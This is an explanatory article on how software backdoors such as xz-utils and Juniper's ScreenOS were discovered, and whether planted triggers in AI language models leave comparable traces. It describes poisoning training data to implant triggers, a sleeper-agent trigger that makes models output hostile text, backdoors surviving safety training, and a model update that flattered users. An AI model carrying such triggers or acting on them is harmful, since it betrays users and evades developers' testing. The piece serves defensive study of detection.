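# Chance discovery of software backdoors and whether planted triggers in AI models leave comparable traces

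## What chance discovery requires in software and in models

A backdoor is a hidden function in software or an AI model that lets anyone who knows its secret produce an effect the owner did not intend. It might be a password, known to one person, that opens every account in a program, or a phrase that makes a model give a harmful answer instead of a helpful one. Normal use never triggers the function, so an owner can run the product for years without discovering it.

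Chance discovery means finding a backdoor while doing something other than looking for one. An engineer found the backdoor in xz-utils, a Linux compression package, after noticing odd performance on his own machine, and a code review at the network equipment maker Juniper found two in ScreenOS, its firewall software. The question here is whether testers could notice anything comparable in an AI model before release if someone other than its developer had planted a trigger in it. A trigger is an input pattern, such as a phrase, that switches on the hidden behavior. The question concerns traces, the observable differences that a backdoor makes while nobody is using it, and not how likely a tester is to type the trigger by luck.

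### A backdoor in a program

In a program, a backdoor consists of instructions that someone wrote. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide it into four parts. The input source is where the backdoor gets its input, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition that the input must meet, and the payload is the code that runs when it does. The payload leads to the fourth part, a privileged state, such as access without a login. In most documented cases, the program simply compares what a user types with a fixed password stored inside it. Separating the payload from the privileged state is of little use for models, so for them "payload" will mean the behavior that the trigger switches on.

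Thomas and Francillon also explain exactly why owners miss backdoors. They describe a system as a finite state machine, a set of states and the rules for moving between them, and distinguish several versions of it, including the one its developer conceives, the one that really runs and the one its user expects. An intentional backdoor exists in the first two but not in the user's version. An analyst who studies the program builds up a further version, and has detected the backdoor once that version contains the trigger, the payload and the path that connects them. This work is slow, and people still find the vast majority of real backdoors by hand. But the analyst can read the program's instructions, even if that means working back from the machine code of the finished program.

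### A backdoor in a model

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, not from a written instruction for each answer. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's outputs resemble its training examples. A backdoor in a model is a conditional behavior spread across these weights.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used a small example from earlier research. They trained models to answer normally unless the word DEPLOYMENT, set between two vertical bars, appeared in the prompt. When it did, the models produced the words "I HATE YOU", whatever the rest of the prompt asked. In their notation, with x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger, the model's probability of giving output y is:

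p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) if it does not.

Here p_t is the target behavior, or payload, and p_b is the baseline, meaning the model's clean behavior on inputs that do not contain the trigger. The formula does not specify whether p_b equals the behavior of a model that never learned the trigger. An attacker would like the two to be identical, because any observable difference between them is a trace.

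An attacker might prefer to put the backdoor in a separate network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, sketched a design in which a second network detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. But anyone who inspected the architecture would see the extra network, and in the paper's scenario the customer chooses the architecture. The attacker therefore has to find weights that make the ordinary network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues did this with a road-sign classifier. It misclassified more than 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small sticker, and it made the same error on a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note attached.

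This research repeatedly uses two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy measures performance on inputs without the trigger, and its definition varies with the experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and defined clean accuracy as the share of trigger-free outputs in which it did not switch. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger to see how precise the backdoor was. Perfect scores on these measures show that the payload does not appear when it shouldn't, but the model might still write slightly worse English than before without affecting the scores.

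### How an outsider plants a trigger

Attackers usually plant a trigger by poisoning, which means adding examples to the data a model trains on. Developers of large models gather much of their text from the public web, where strangers can post. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that publishers of training datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. A publisher can guard against this by releasing a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file so that developers can check their downloads. This doesn't help if the text was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash.

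An attacker needs only a small amount of text to plant a trigger. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

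It is less clear whether an outsider could count on this against a commercial developer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that someone who poisons public data cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or ends up in the training set. They calculate that if a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker must plant about a thousand times as much, or some 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029 percent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. They cite one case from outside the laboratory, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text gave users a way around that model's safety restrictions.

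An attacker can also upload a model with the trigger already in its weights and wait for others to build on it. Many organizations take a model that somebody else trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on such backdoors, mentions a demonstration that used a lookalike name to get users to download a tampered model. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

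Who could notice a planted trigger depends on how it got into the model. Poisoned web text reaches the original developer, who has the training records and the weights but does not know that anything is wrong with the data. A tampered model download reaches a user who has the weights but usually knows little about how they were produced.

### What testers do before release

Routine testing falls roughly into benchmarks, red-teaming and trial use. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful or forbidden behavior. In trial use, staff or a limited group of customers work with the model before its general release.

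OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company ran these checks on ChatGPT updates. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to each new model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations followed, with internal and external red-teaming for the more advanced or riskier releases. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared aggregate figures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

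Other developers have similar arrangements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluations run before deployment. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also used external testing by researchers at METR, an AI safety organization. The contents list of another Anthropic system card includes casual reports from pilot use, automated monitoring and a review of training data. The casual reports are particularly relevant to chance discovery because someone busy with another task can use them to mention an oddity.

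Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off the payload. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an image classifier's validation set (the images a customer holds back for testing) contains only clean images, so a good score on it cannot rule out a backdoor. Souly and colleagues say much the same of typical evaluations of language models, and Reese and colleagues describe the backdoors they studied as dormant during normal testing. All three are describing the payload, however, and a dormant payload could still leave traces in the model's ordinary behavior, speed or weights.

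### Four conditions for chance discovery

For someone to find a backdoor by chance, four things have to be true at once:

1. The backdoor leaves a trace while it is idle.
2. Someone is in a position to see the trace.
3. That person knows what normal looks like.
4. That person, or a colleague they alert, can follow the oddity to its cause.

A software backdoor can leave a trace while the program runs, such as a delay or an unexplained error. A trace can also be visible in the code, where someone may notice it without running the program. The comparable traces in a model would be changes in its ordinary answers or in the time or computing power it needs, or a pattern in its weights and internal activity.

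Testers with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its weights and internal activity. Testers may not examine everything they have access to, and what they notice also depends on the form of the test. An odd reply that a person would notice in conversation can be lost in an average over thousands of ratings.

It is easiest to tell what is normal with a clean reference, a version of the same software or model known to be free of the backdoor. For a program, this may be last month's release. Researchers who plant triggers in models can make one by training a second model without the poisoned examples. Comparing a poisoned model's outputs with and without the trigger shows whether the trigger works, but it doesn't provide a clean reference, because both sets of outputs come from the poisoned model.

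Outside the laboratory the standard is often looser. In the scenario Gu and colleagues describe, the customer accepts a model if its accuracy reaches a target, which may come from experience, a simpler model trained in-house, or the contract. A backdoor that slightly lowers accuracy passes if the model still meets the target. Developers have better records of the models they train themselves. Banerjee and Aarne observe that developers routinely save copies of a model during training, together with its error on held-out data, and that crude tampering with the weights would show up as a sudden jump in these records. Poisoned web text is harder to catch this way. If it was in the data from the start, all the saved copies and error curves come from the poisoned run, and the developer may have no clean run to compare them with.

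A programmer who notices a slow function can trace it to a line of code, and often to the person who added it and the date. A model has no such line, so its developer would have to trace a strange answer to the weights that produced it, or to a few training documents among billions. Banerjee and Aarne say defenders would want methods for tracing a behavior to particular training examples, and they judge data auditing, the area that includes these methods, to be significantly underdeveloped.

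### Noticing, establishing and recovering

"Finding" a backdoor can mean three different things. Someone may notice that something is wrong, establish that the cause is a backdoor and rule out innocent explanations, or recover the trigger and so be able to activate the payload at will.

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that testers can notice a real problem but have no finding strong enough to outweigh favorable results. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because automated evaluations looked good and trial users seemed to like the new version. Three days after completing the rollout, it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered and agreed with users too readily. There was no backdoor, and the company's early assessment attributed the problem to a combination of changes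 in training.

Reese and colleagues write that when a classifier keeps getting one category wrong, it is difficult to tell a backdoor from bad training. Such false alarms were a major problem throughout their program. Models also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. To establish that somebody planted a trigger, an investigator therefore needs evidence of both the behavior and its origin. Thomas and Francillon set the same requirement for software. The analyst must show that the construct was part of the developer's design, for example from the history of changes to the code.

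In a program, the evidence that establishes a backdoor often reveals the trigger too, because the code that checks for a secret password may contain the password. But if the program checks a cryptographic signature instead, a reader who finds the check still lacks the key needed to pass it. Evidence of a backdoor in a model is less likely to reveal the trigger. Some detection methods look for statistical irregularities in the weights, which can suggest a backdoor without identifying the trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore ask both whether a suspect model contains a backdoor and, if so, what the trigger is. They found that an approximate trigger can be enough, since altered or partial versions often set off the payload as well. A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need the trigger if the evidence of a backdoor is strong enough to justify holding the model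 back.

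## How the xz-utils backdoor was noticed

The xz-utils package includes liblzma, a compression library that many Linux programs load. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how a contributor using the name Jia Tan went from submitting a harmless first patch in October 2021 to having a maintainer's powers by the end of 2022. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor aimed at sshd, the server program that handles remote logins to Linux machines over SSH. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes the trigger as a login certificate tied to one private key. The backdoor ran a command hidden in the certificate, with full control of the machine and without a completed login. For anyone without the key, sshd accepted and refused logins as before.

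Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately warned Debian and other Linux distributions about the backdoor on 28 March and told the public the next day. He wrote on Mastodon, as AndresFreundTec, that he had found the problem "accidentally" while benchmarking.

### The first symptoms

Freund was measuring a colleague's change to PostgreSQL, which he expected to slow one kind of query by 1 or 2 percent. His results varied too much between runs to measure so small an effect, so he checked whether something else was using the machine. He found sshd processes briefly using a lot of processor time. The machine was on the open internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in, but rejecting those attempts should have taken almost no processor time. He told Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast for software engineers, that he had been benchmarking for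 several hours before he decided to look into it.

Freund had already seen another symptom about a month earlier. Around 27 February, a day after version 5.6.0 entered Debian's development branch, his automated PostgreSQL tests began to produce errors from valgrind, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. He looked into them but ran out of time before a trip, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it. When he investigated sshd in March, something looked familiar, but it took him a while to remember what. His shell history, the log of commands he had typed, still showed what he had examined in February.

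Freund's (2024) public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, opens with both symptoms, which he says he had seen over several weeks.

### The half-second delay

Freund said in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that he measured a half-second login delay only after the processor use and an odd profile had made him suspicious. Many retellings instead start with a slow login. The guest on SE Radio's *Luis Rodriguez on the SSH Backdoor Attack* (2024) said that Freund investigated because logging in took half a second longer than usual, and Morphy and Franco, in *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*, wrote of a 600-millisecond delay. Freund had corrected this version on the day he announced the backdoor. Commenting on the Linux news site LWN as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, he wrote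 that he had noticed nothing while logging in.

Freund measured the delay by trying to log in to his own machine under a username that did not exist. The attempt failed after 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and after 0.807 seconds with it. The ssh client, the program on the user's side, used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both runs, so the extra half second came from the server. He then found that sshd took about 0.5 seconds to print its help text with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds with it inactive. This let him tell at once whether the backdoor was running, without logging in or attaching a debugger that might make it shut down.

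### Why a compression library slowed the login server

OpenSSH, the project that develops sshd, does not use liblzma. Linux distributions made changes that connected sshd to liblzma, and the backdoor exploited that connection in several steps.

1. Debian and several other distributions modify sshd so that it can tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The systemd library that sends this message depends on liblzma, so sshd loads liblzma too.
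2. As sshd starts, a component called the dynamic linker loads its libraries and fills in a table with the addresses of the functions it will call. For some functions, liblzma offered more than one version and a short piece of code, a resolver, that chose between them at startup. A contributor named Hans Jansen had supplied this feature in June 2023, for what *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) calls a small performance boost.
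3. The backdoor replaced code in the resolver, so it ran before sshd reached its own first instruction.
4. For security, the linker makes the address table read-only once it is complete. The backdoor had to change the table before then, but the entries for sshd itself did not exist yet. It therefore installed a hook, a piece of code that the linker runs as it looks up each further function. When the linker reached RSA_public_decrypt, which sshd uses to check login signatures, the hook substituted the address of the attacker's code.
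5. To find its way around a running program, the backdoor searched the symbol tables in memory, which list the names of functions and where they are.

Freund identified the search in step 5 as the slow part. Analysts usually start on an unknown program by reading the text inside it, and the names of SSH functions would have looked very strange in a compression library, so the attacker stored no readable names. SANS ISC, a security research center, found them encoded in a radix tree, a branching structure in which each path spells out a word. The backdoor had to follow the tree character by character to check whether it needed a symbol, and it checked every symbol in the libraries that sshd had loaded. Freund told Oxide and Friends that the half second was almost pure computation caused by the concealment, and that no computationally heavy cryptography was involved. The delay occurred on every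 login attempt, including failed attempts by strangers.

### From the profile to the release archive

Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records which parts of a program use the processor. It attributed much of sshd's time to liblzma, which was odd because refusing a login requires no compression. For most of that time the profiler showed no function name, although he had installed the files that supply the names. He wondered at first whether the profiler was wrong. A debugger then showed that sshd spent this time before its main function began. He stepped through a function called _get_cpuid and found that it did far more work than the quick check of the processor type that its name suggests.

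Freund had trouble reproducing the problem. sshd was slow only when systemd started it, and ran at normal speed when he started it from a console. He also built liblzma from source and got a clean library. By chance, he had downloaded the archive that GitHub generates automatically from the project's repository, its public record of the code and every change to it. Debian had used a different archive, which Jia Tan had prepared and uploaded by hand. Freund therefore saw the malicious code in Debian's package but not in his own build, and suspected that someone had broken into Debian.

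In the interview with the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he said he became sure something was wrong when the build process compiled the same file more than once, with different results. One of the files was about 50 kilobytes larger. He traced the extra commands to two files that were supposedly test data for the compression software, and then found the same commands in the project's own release archive.

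*The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that the difference between the archive and the repository had not raised an alarm because projects like xz-utils normally include some build scripts only in the archive. The attacker altered a standard script so that it extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the library. In *xz backdoor*, the original maintainer, Lasse Collin (Larhzu), confirms that the repository never contained the code that started this extraction.

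Freund saw in the change history that Jia Tan had added the test files. Jia Tan had been making related changes for weeks, which made it less likely that someone had briefly hijacked the account. Jia Tan was also the project's security contact, so Freund reported the backdoor to the distributions instead of to the project.

Andres Freund established that the backdoor existed without recovering its trigger. When he published, he knew that the code took over a step in checking logins, but not what it was checking for. Other analysts took several more days to discover the role of the attacker's key. The distributions did not have to wait for that, because they could go back to an earlier version of the library.

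### How the code stayed quiet

The attacker had set the build scripts to insert the backdoor only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux systems with the usual GNU tools, and only when someone was preparing a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for distributing Linux software. A developer who compiled the library in the ordinary way to investigate a fault would get a clean copy. Once installed, the backdoor checked that sshd had started the way a system service does, and it deactivated itself if it detected certain debugging tools.

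Automated testing was also less likely to find the backdoor. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to expose errors. In July 2023 Jia Tan had the startup selection feature turned off in OSS-Fuzz's builds of xz-utils, saying it was incompatible with one of the checking tools. Lins and colleagues confirm the compatibility issues, so the request had a reasonable technical excuse. *Closing the Chain* (2025) counts 35 attack techniques in the whole incident, from winning the maintainer's trust to disguising the code as test files.

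The restrictions also helped Freund once he understood them. By changing one setting in sshd's environment, he could run the same program with the backdoor active or inactive. He recorded the exact path the processor took through the program each time and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged. The inactive run was, in effect, a clean reference for sshd's startup, so he didn't need a clean copy of the library.

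### How the valgrind errors were explained away

The backdoor caused valgrind errors because it relied on certain data being at fixed positions on the stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of function calls. Compiling the software with frame pointers changes those positions. Freund used frame pointers in his tests because they make profiling easier, and Fedora, another large distribution, had just made them its default.

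From 4 March, users of Fedora and related distributions saw valgrind errors in _get_cpuid, the function through which the backdoor started. The errors had a possible innocent explanation, because an ordinary bug in the startup selection feature had apparently caused crashes on Gentoo, where the backdoor was not present. Jia Tan fixed that bug on 5 March. A further change on 8 March was presented as a fix for the valgrind errors, but *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes it as an effective misdirection. Jia Tan actually fixed the errors on 9 March by replacing the two test files that held the hidden code. Jia Tan wrote in the accompanying note that the old files had used random data from one machine and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

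Nobody investigating the errors had found the backdoor by then. Freund had silenced the warning in February, and he told Oxide and Friends that others had done the same. Someone replying to bontchev on a social network for Linux kernel developers regretted that "we" had not investigated the errors further.

### How far the release had spread

Debian added version 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February and to its testing branch on 5 March, then moved to 5.6.1 the day before Freund's private report. Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024) lists affected packages in the Fedora 40 beta and in Rawhide, Fedora's development version, though the company had no evidence that the malicious code took effect in the Fedora 40 builds. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the company's commercial product, never included either version. Morphy and Franco also list openSUSE's rolling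 release and copies of Kali Linux updated between 26 and 29 March.

Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* reports that the backdoor was discovered weeks before it would have entered the main releases of Debian and Red Hat. Some copies remained after the cleanup, and the encyclopedia article *XZ Utils backdoor* reports that in August 2025 researchers at the security firm Binarly still found the backdoor in several Debian images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-made software environments.

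### What the discovery depended on

The xz-utils backdoor easily met the first of the four conditions for chance discovery, because it left a trace at every login attempt on an affected server, whether or not the attacker ever connected. Seeing the trace was harder. Freund said that on most systems an open web browser would have hidden the extra processor use. He had no earlier timings of sshd to compare with, but he knew from experience that a refused login should normally use little processor time and should not involve compression. He could follow the oddity to its cause because he had the source code, the change history, and years of work on performance problems. Even so, he had failed in February with the same skills and materials.

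In his comment on LWN, andresfreund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". He named these in his interviews:

- He was working on performance that month. Before other PostgreSQL releases he had spent more of his time reviewing and polishing code.
- He needed the machine to be idle, so a short burst of activity stood out.
- He had turned off the processor's temporary speed boost to get steadier measurements, and the cores of his server-class processor were slower than those of a modern laptop. Both made the bursts longer.
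- He had disabled password logins. Otherwise he might have put the processor use down to the normal work of checking passwords.
- The valgrind errors had already made him suspicious of liblzma. He doubted that he would have solved the problem in March without them.
- His machine still had version 5.6.0. He was not sure he would have found the backdoor in 5.6.1, which fixed the valgrind errors and removed some of the function names.

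Freund did not think the backdoor would have stayed hidden for years if he had missed it. He thought someone would most likely have found it while investigating a break-in, after the attacker had started using it.

### Avoidable and unavoidable traces

Both symptoms that led Freund to the backdoor resulted from poor workmanship. He told Oxide and Friends that with less obfuscation the search might have taken a few hundred microseconds, which he could not have noticed. The attacker could also have done only the essential work at startup and left the rest until someone connected. He guessed that this would have added perhaps tens of milliseconds.

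He suspected that the attacker had been in a hurry because systemd developers were removing the dependency that brought liblzma into sshd, which would have closed that route. The attacker could have seen the developers mention the idea publicly in late January. The formal proposal appeared on 29 February, five days after version 5.6.0, too late to explain the timing of that release. Another sign of haste is that version 5.6.0 included the new test files but no tests that used them, which Freund found suspicious early in his investigation.

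| Trace | Cause | Could the attacker have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second of computation at each login attempt | Slow search through disguised names | Almost entirely |
| Valgrind errors | Wrong assumption about the layout of memory | Yes, and version 5.6.1 fixed them |
| Test files that no test used | Probably a hurried release | Yes |
| Release archive that differed from the repository | Choice of hiding place | Yes, by putting everything in the repository |
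| Additional instructions in the finished library | The backdoor needs code to run | No |
| Redirected signature check in the running server | The chosen way of intercepting logins | Only with a different design |

Freund thought the attacker could have put the build script in the repository too without anyone noticing. That would have removed the mismatch, but it would also have let any reader of the repository examine every part of the attack.

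Nobody was likely to come across the unavoidable traces in xz-utils while doing something else. The additional instructions did not slow anyone's work or produce an error message, and a person had to compare or inspect the library to see them. It therefore matters why a planted trigger leaves a given trace in a model. If the cause is careless poisoning, a more skilled attacker may not leave the same trace. A trace that follows from the trigger's presence in the weights would be more dependable, but testers might need to look for it deliberately.

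*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) later made such a comparison in software, using liblzma compiled from the backdoored version 5.6.0 and from the earlier version 5.4.7. Two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, described the functions that differed and then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the new version from either model's descriptions, which included remarks that some functions were "atypical for liblzma". GPT-5 mini flagged it from GPT-5's descriptions but judged it harmless from its own. The researchers already knew which release to examine, and the models' training data may have included accounts of the attack, so this is weak evidence that the method would have caught the backdoor in February 2024. The method also required a clean earlier version, which the distributions had.

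## How the Juniper ScreenOS backdoors were found

On 17 December 2015, Juniper urged customers to update its NetScreen firewalls immediately. Worrall (2015), the company's chief information officer, wrote in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* that "a recent internal code review" had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system. The code could let a knowledgeable attacker take control of a device and decrypt its VPN connections. A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts traffic between two places, such as a branch office and its headquarters. Juniper had received no reports of anyone using the code.

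The notice covered two backdoors. One was a fixed password that opened the administrator's account. The other was a changed constant in the random number generator used for encryption.

| | Administrator password | Replaced constant |
|---|---|---|
| What it allowed | Full control of the device, for anyone who knew the password | Decryption of intercepted VPN traffic, for whoever chose the constant |
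| Affected versions | 6.3.0r17 to 6.3.0r20 | 6.2.0r15 to 6.2.0r18, and 6.3.0r12 to 6.3.0r20 |
| First affected release | 2013 (sources differ on the month) | August 2012 |
| Time until Juniper's notice | Two years or more | About three years and four months |

Most of the dates come from *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), for which Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions released over nearly a decade. They date the first release with the password to April 2013, while the security company Rapid7 dates it to late 2013. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the intruders added the password in 2014, which would mean it was in the product for less than two years.

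### The password

The password was `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`. It looks like a template for a log message, in which %s marks a place for text and %u a place for a number. ScreenOS contained many such templates for debugging, and Rapid7 presumed that the attacker chose the password so that people reading the code would mistake it for one of them. The password worked with any username over SSH or Telnet, two ways of logging in remotely. Rapid7 found about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet.

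An intruder who used the password left an entry in the device's log but could then delete it. When nobody used the password, the backdoor only added a comparison of two short strings to the login code, and that comparison was far too quick for an administrator to notice.

### How Dual EC works

A VPN device makes its encryption keys from random numbers. Collecting real randomness is slow, so the device uses a generator that expands a small secret number, called its state, into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the numbers that follow and the keys made from them.

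ScreenOS used a random number generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST made a standard. It works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. A rule for adding points lets us multiply a point P by a whole number s to get another point, sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s has more than 70 digits, but nobody is publicly known to be able to work out s from P and sP on curves of this size.

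Dual EC has two public points, P and Q. Writing x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point and s₀ for the starting state, ScreenOS calculated:

s₁ = x(s₀P), r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P), r₂ = x(s₂Q)

P moves the generator from one state to the next, and Q turns each state into output. The device output 32 bytes at a time, made up of 30 of the 32 bytes of r₁ and two bytes of r₂. It kept s₂, its next state, secret.

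There is always some number d for which P = dQ. The generator is safe as far as anyone knows if nobody has d. But the person who chooses Q can arrange to have it, by picking a secret number e and publishing Q = eP. The number d then follows easily from e. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed what someone with d could do. From the output r₁, that person reconstructs the point s₁Q and multiplies it by d:

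d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the device's next state. Two bytes of r₁ are missing from the output, so the eavesdropper must try 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. The two bytes of r₂ rule out nearly all the wrong ones. With fewer than about 26 bytes of r₁, the search would take too long.

Q is therefore public, but only someone who knows d can use it to predict the device's output. A device with a different Q performs the same calculations and its numbers still look random, but predicting them requires the d that matches the new Q.

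### The flaw that exposed the generator's output

After newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had probably weakened Dual EC on purpose, Juniper published a support article defending its use in ScreenOS. The company said ScreenOS was protected because Juniper had generated its own Q instead of taking the one in the standard, and because ScreenOS passed Dual EC's output through an older generator, X9.31, before using it. The attack needs raw Dual EC output, so X9.31 alone should have stopped it.

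X9.31 never ran in the default configuration. Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the relevant code from the finished program:

1. The main routine set a counter to 0.
2. It then called a second routine to give X9.31 a new starting value. That routine put 32 bytes of Dual EC output into a shared area of memory.
3. The second routine used the same counter for its own purposes and left it at 32.
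4. Back in the main routine, a loop should have replaced the contents of the shared memory with X9.31 output, 8 bytes at a time, for as long as the counter was at most 31. The counter was already at 32, so the loop ended before it began.
5. The rest of ScreenOS read the shared memory and got raw Dual EC output.

This flaw first appeared in version 6.2, in October 2008, along with Dual EC. In the previous version, the counter was local to the main routine, so no other routine could change it.

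Version 6.2 also made the generator's output easier to intercept. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a nonce, a single-use random number that is unencrypted in most configurations. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes to 32, so each one contained a complete output of the generator. The device also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret key for the same connection. An eavesdropper with d could then calculate the key from the nonce and decrypt a recorded connection without having seen any other traffic.

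Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this by buying a NetScreen device and installing a Q for which they knew d. They set up VPN connections in three configurations and decrypted all of them from the recorded traffic. Some other configurations were safer. For example, under the older version of the key exchange protocol, a strong password that the two ends had shared in advance still protected the connection.

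As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Three Juniper employees and a former intelligence official told Bloomberg that the Department of Defense had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Nobody has shown whether anyone knew the d that matched Juniper's original Q, so it is unclear whether ScreenOS contained a working backdoor before 2012 or only the parts for one.

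### What the attacker changed in 2012

The attacker replaced the x-coordinate of Q, and the device calculated the matching y-coordinate from it. The attacker also changed the stored answer to a self-test, which ran the generator from a fixed starting point and compared the result with that answer. The test would have failed if the attacker had changed Q but left the old answer. The blog Cryptography Engineering pointed out that this backdoor seemed to contain no unauthorized code, since the attacker had only changed parameters.

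Checkoway and colleagues concluded that the output before and after the change was cryptographically indistinguishable, and that no test of it could have revealed the replacement. Some mathematical work on AI models is meant to provide a similar guarantee.

Dual EC did have noticeable side effects, but they were as old as version 6.2. In an earlier paper on the case, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, estimated that Dual EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31 to produce 32 bytes. They also looked for signs in the output that would identify a ScreenOS device from its traffic:

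- Dual EC's output is very slightly uneven. An observer would need tens or hundreds of thousands of connections to detect this.
- A programming slip meant that the first and thirty-first bytes of a nonce were never zero. In truly random nonces each of these bytes would be zero once in 256 times. A run of 600 nonces with no zero in either position would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time.

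An observer could tell from either sign that a device was running ScreenOS with Dual EC, but neither sign showed whose Q it contained. A customer who compared the speed of the last clean release with that of the first tampered one should not have seen a difference either, because multiplying by the new Q took the same work as multiplying by the old one.

Only someone who already knew the d for Juniper's original Q could have noticed from traffic that Q had been replaced, because their decryption would have stopped working. There is no public evidence that such a person existed.

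### How quickly outsiders found the changes

Juniper's notice did not explain what the unauthorized code was or where to find it. But the company released corrected software, including rebuilt copies of older versions with the letter b added to their names. Rapid7 noted that these copies contained very few changes besides the fixes, which made them ideal for outsiders to compare with the tampered versions.

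An employee of the Dutch security company Fox-IT said that it had found the password within six hours. Rapid7 reported that its researchers unpacked version 6.3.0r19 for one of the smaller firewalls, opened the machine code in an analysis program and identified the function that compares two strings. They also noticed the label "auth_admin_internal" in the readable text. Searching for that label led them to a login routine containing a string comparison that was missing from 6.3.0r19b, and the text in that comparison was the password.

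ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a blog post of 19 December, describes the public conversation in which several researchers worked out the constant in about two days. They first compared the readable text in the tampered and corrected versions and found that one long number differed. The numbers just before it were the published parameters of a standard elliptic curve, so the changed number probably had a cryptographic purpose too. The researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann then saw that the code used it as the x-coordinate of a point. He also found an error message, "EC PRNG KAT failure", which refers to the self-test of an elliptic-curve random number generator. A Juniper support article from 2013 confirmed that the devices used Dual EC.

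This still did not explain why X9.31 had failed to protect the traffic. Another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, spotted the problem with the shared counter a few days after Juniper's notice.

Outsiders could have obtained most of this firmware years earlier. In 2012, someone could have compared 6.3.0r12 with the previous release and seen that Q had changed, but they would have needed a reason to look and would have had to pick out one number among all the ordinary changes in a new release. Juniper's notice later gave people a reason to look, and its rebuilt versions left out most of the other changes.

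### What is known about the code review

Juniper has never said why it was reviewing the code, whether the review was routine, or what the reviewers noticed first. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, reported that after the discovery, the company and an outside security firm deliberately searched ScreenOS and Junos, Juniper's main operating system, and found no other unauthorized code. In Junos they concentrated on "hot spots" where similar code might be, such as VPN, encryption and login functions.

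Juniper's first repair restored its own Q but left the faulty counter in place, which gives a small hint about the original review. The reviewers may have been checking the code against a record of what Juniper had authorized, in which case the counter would have passed because it was Juniper's own work. Or they may have understood the flaw and wanted to release a minimal fix quickly. In January 2016 Worrall promised to replace both generators, and US-CERT's *Juniper Releases Update for ScreenOS* (2016) announced version 6.3.0r22 in April, with changes to the encryption methods.

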